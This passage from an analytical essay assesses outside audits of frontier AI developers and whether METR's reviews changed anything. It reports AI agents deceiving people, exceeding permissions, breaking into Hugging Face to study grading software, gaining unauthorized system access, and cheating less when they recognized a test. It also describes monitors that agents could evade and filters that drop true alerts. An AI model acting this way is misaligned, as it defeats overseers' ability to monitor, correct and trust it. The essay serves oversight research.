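The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified reviewers. MultiState notes that the Illinois timetable gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If too few auditors are ready, developers may hire firms that can check paperwork but can't tell whether a capability test is any good. The EU and the FRONTIER Act allow for a shortage by excusing developers who can't find an evaluator or by delaying the duty until a licensed organisation has capacity. Either approach leaves models without a required outside review for as long as the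 shortage lasts.

Methods are also unsettled. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed standards yet for judging whether a model is dangerous. Two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest, so a law that attached penalties to their conclusions would punish some developers for their choice of reviewer. This objection is much weaker against a compliance audit, because there is usually a record of whether a company ran a promised test.

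The fees are small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would start at about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. Staff time and delay are probably a greater burden. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may lack staff experienced in giving outsiders secure access, and that longer evaluations could interfere with release schedules. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations. Different rules in each state would add to the work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an industry group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate covers all state AI laws and rests on the group's own assumptions, so it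 is of little use for judging the cost of audits.

Box-ticking is the most serious danger for compliance audits. A developer that promises ten specific tests can fail its audit by running nine, while one that promises "appropriate testing" will nearly always pass. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. Illinois lists topics that a framework must cover but doesn't set a standard for most of them.

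An annual audit can also go out of date quickly, because a developer may release several models between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. They also want an official body to check the auditors, as one does for those of American public companies.

These objections are good reasons to introduce compulsory review in stages, but not to leave review entirely to developers. Compliance audits can come first because they need less new science. In the meantime, lawmakers could require every compliance report to state on its first page whether the auditor tested the model and reached a view on how dangerous it is.

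## Whether outside reviews have changed anything

Compulsory reviews will cost developers money and time, so it matters whether the voluntary ones have made a difference. A review has had an effect if it led the developer to do something it would not otherwise have done. Outsiders rarely know what a company would otherwise have done, but they can ask four simpler questions:

1. Did the reviewer finish before the developer made the decision that the review concerned?
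2. Did the developer change the text of its report?
3. Did it change a test, a safeguard or a release?
4. Did later events support what the reviewer said?

A late outside review can still influence the next model, and a developer can ignore a reviewer who is right.

The evidence that a review caused a change also varies in strength. Versions of a document from before and after the review are good evidence. A developer's statement that a review prompted a change is weaker, because companies like to appear responsive. The weakest evidence is only that a change came after someone asked for it. For example, a reader commenting on the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complained that Anthropic had published only a few lines about Claude blackmailing developers in tests. Another commenter later linked to a full Anthropic study of the subject, but Anthropic may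 have already been working on that study when the reader complained.

### How late the reviews came

METR (2025) published its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 159 days after the release of Opus 4. Its two reviews of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 came out 35 and 92 days after that model's release. The delays have two parts:

| Review | Release to start of review | Start of review to publication | Total |
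|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | 90 days | 69 days | 159 days |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage | 6 days | 29 days | 35 days |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | 29 days | 63 days | 92 days |

METR received every draft after the release, so it could not have met the release dates by working faster. Anthropic had always planned to publish the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after launch. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it published the report on 10 February, and METR's official review began the next day.

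At that pace, a developer that wanted a published review before a release would have to finish its report at least a month earlier. But it could get the reviewer's objections sooner, and take them into account before the release even if the public had to wait for the review. In the review of automated research, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days. The other 44 days went to drafts, an updated version and Anthropic's check of the text. In the sabotage review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a full draft after two weeks.

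### The test applied to each review

Two reviews came early enough to influence a release. OpenAI's reviewers commented on the gpt-oss tests before the final experiments, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as a predeployment evaluation. In the table, "no evidence" means no public evidence of a change, though the developer may have made one privately.

| Review | Before the decision? | Change to the text | Change to a test, safeguard or release | Later events |
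|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Brand's retest of Meta's cyber tests, 2024 | No | No evidence | No evidence | The retest itself settled the point |
| *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, June 2025 | No | No evidence | No evidence | Partly supported it: by August, companies said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons |
| Comments on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes: OpenAI added and corrected tests | Unclear |
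| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | No | Yes | Anthropic said METR sped up some changes to training | Supported it: related training faults affected later models |
| METR on Opus 4.6 and sabotage, March 2026 | No | Yes | Possibly: wider monitoring by August | Mixed |
| METR's attempt to evade Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | No, the system was in use | Not applicable | Yes: Anthropic fixed some weaknesses | Anthropic said it already knew of worse ones |
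| METR on Opus 4.6 and automated research, May 2026 | No | METR expected two corrections | Possibly: a new test by August | No sign that the verdict was wrong |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No single decision | Not applicable | No evidence | Partly supported it |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | Mixed |
| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety case, 2026 | No | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear |
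| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | No, the system was in use | Not applicable | OpenAI said it had fixed flaws | Too early |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | No | Yes: OpenAI used the findings in its own account | No evidence | Too early |
| METR on Anthropic's August risk report, autumn 2026 | No | No evidence | No evidence | Too early |

The comments on gpt-oss and METR's attempt to evade Anthropic's monitoring are the only two of the thirteen reviews with a well-documented effect on a test or safeguard. For two more, the evidence of an effect is the developer's own statement. There is no public evidence that any of the thirteen delayed or stopped a release.

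METR's progress report to its supporters describes its findings, publications and new staff, but doesn't mention any changes that developers made in response. METR had reason to include any such changes, since supporters would presumably want to know if their money had made a model safer. Confidentiality may explain some of the omission.

### What Anthropic did after METR's advice

METR's two reviews of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 document how Anthropic revised its draft, but it is less clear whether the public report was revised too. When METR published its reviews on 12 March, it said only that it expected the public report to be updated in the same way. In May it again expected corrections, to the account of the staff survey, but none are listed in Anthropic's log of policy updates up to 26 May.

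Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, better shows how it responded to METR's broader recommendations. METR had advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from 10% of use to nearly 100%. By August, according to thezvi's commentary, one monitor covered most employees' use of the most common agent software and read all output that included written reasoning. A second monitor read prompts and outputs, but only for a 25% sample of cases in which an agent might do something with serious consequences. Anthropic didn't monitor some non-coding work, or steps in which the model used no tools.

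This is a large increase in coverage, but the monitors may still miss a lot. Anthropic passes the monitors' alerts through a second stage, which reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the correct alerts. If a monitor flagged 90 of 100 harmful actions and the second stage discarded 60% of those alerts, employees would see only 36 of the 100.

METR had also asked for a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities than a survey of sixteen people, and thought such tests were still feasible to build. In August Anthropic introduced CoBench, which measures how many problems from the company's past work a model can trace to their root cause. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%.

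A numerical test with a stated threshold is a clear improvement on the survey, but the 85% threshold needs a better explanation. Anthropic left out problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably solve. If these were 40% of the original set and Model 2 could solve them all, its score on the whole set would be about 78% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.628 ≈ 0.78). Readers therefore need to know how many problems Anthropic removed and why 85% is the right threshold for the rest. The threshold also concerns full replacement, although METR had objected in May that AI could greatly speed up research well before that.

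Anthropic did more to address METR's complaint that the company had given no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR had suggested asking experts who had tried to automate their own work. The February report had not compared AI research with other fields, but for the August report Anthropic considered several, including biotechnology, semiconductors and robotics. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee, so the evidence is thin.

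There is less evidence that Anthropic adopted two of METR's other recommendations. METR wanted survey answers that distinguished a very small chance from one just under 50%. thezvi mentions only that substantial numbers of engineers now thought Claude might be able to replace junior staff within several months. METR had also advised using several different models, with human checks, to look for training tasks that reward seeking power. thezvi describes Claude Mythos doing this alone.

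Some of the changes closely match METR's advice. METR plausibly influenced them, but this is unproven, and Anthropic had its own reasons to make them. It had already admitted that its old research tests were no longer useful, and the security incidents that summer were a strong argument for more monitoring.

### Thresholds since the 2025 critique

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds. He thought this "should be easy". One of his examples was a test of attacks on three simulated networks. Anthropic had written only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three. The older model had passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic concluded that it was not dangerous.

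CoBench's 85% is the kind of statement he wanted. However, Anthropic had published numerical thresholds before June 2025, and its February 2026 survey had none. OpenAI told METR in 2025 that it had registered thresholds in advance, but kept them private. These examples don't show a general improvement after the critique.

Stating a threshold also achieves little if the developer moves it when a model gets close. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons in the August report, and thezvi thinks the weapons threshold became narrower. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. If he is right, a reviewer should look more closely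 at how a developer makes decisions than at the threshold in its policy.

### Conclusions that Anthropic revised

Anthropic has changed two of its published risk ratings, but apparently not because of METR's reviews. It corrected one of them, the February rating, after realizing it had overlooked its contractors' feedback platforms. METR couldn't have been expected to find this gap, because it had reviewed only the chapter on automated research.

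According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The flaw stayed open for several weeks. Someone who knows about a specific problem can be more useful than a reviewer who must guess where to look, so reviewers should give such people a safe way to contact them.

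Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR had called several of the arguments for "very low" weak in March, but Anthropic changed the rating only after the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic made the change because of those incidents and maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

### Whether the reviewers were right

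METR's best prediction came from its study of four companies' internal use of AI. In May 2026 it concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or to appear to have finished them. Two months later, OpenAI agents given impossible tasks broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading software worked.

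This is the behaviour METR had described, on a much larger scale. METR had also said it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents did something egregious to gain long-term power, and the attack on Hugging Face seems consistent with that. But METR warned only that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible" in the coming months. It gave no probability and didn't define what would count, so it is hard to say how good the forecast was.

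METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol has held up less well. In June, METR inferred that because OpenAI had noticed milder misbehaviour, it would probably notice dangerous tendencies too. That summer, METR and Redwood found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

The incidents at Anthropic bear on METR's earlier agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. In a separate UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorized actions there. Anthropic and UK AISI had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards.

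These incidents don't contradict METR's finding, which was about the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6. None of them came close to a catastrophe, and Mythos 5 was a later model. But they weaken one of METR's reasons, that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an incident. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and Anthropic found the three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one of the three. In public use, many more people are watching and victims can complain, so METR's reasoning was better than the 2% figure implies, but METR should still have given less weight to a few weeks without a major incident.

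Redwood Research argued in 2026 that developers and METR both overrate current alignment assessments. The main reason for doubting these assessments is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic claimed in August that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its results. thezvi thinks it could undermine them considerably, especially if the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model has the most to gain from passing.

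An Anthropic experiment supports the doubters. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, then gave it impossible programming tasks. When they presented the tasks as a test of cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test called for honest behaviour. Telling the original model that it was a test made no significant difference. An assessment that both models recognized as a test would therefore have underestimated cheating in the model trained to pursue high scores.

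Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of the tests it does. If it recognizes half of them, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. If it recognizes 99%, its chance of passing is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of safety. A developer needs to know how often a dangerous model would recognize the tests to interpret the record, and that may be more often than a harmless model would.

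The criticism applies more to Anthropic than to METR, which had raised the problem itself when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In its study of the four companies, METR gave little weight to tests of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of the model's limited abilities and its record in use. As models become more capable, those reasons will get weaker, and the case for low risk will depend more on the alignment tests that Redwood distrusts.

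### Effects that leave no record

A developer that expects an outsider to read its evidence may drop a weak claim from the first draft or repeat a doubtful test, and no outsider would know. thezvi was impressed by how many alarming facts Anthropic chose to disclose in August. The prospect of another METR review may have encouraged this, but so may the company's own values or the fear of a leak. Expecting a review can also make a report worse, because the developer may write vague claims, which are harder to criticise than precise ones.

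The Gujarat factory experiment could measure such effects because the researchers changed the audit rules for some factories and not others. There are too few frontier developers for that, but one developer could run a similar experiment on the chapters of its own risk report. Before anyone starts writing, it would choose half the chapters at random for outside review and tell the people writing them. People who didn't know which chapters had been chosen would then count the unsupported claims in every first draft. If the chosen chapters averaged 10 and the others 18, the prospect of review probably made their writers more careful, although the developer would need to repeat the experiment over several reports to rule out chance.
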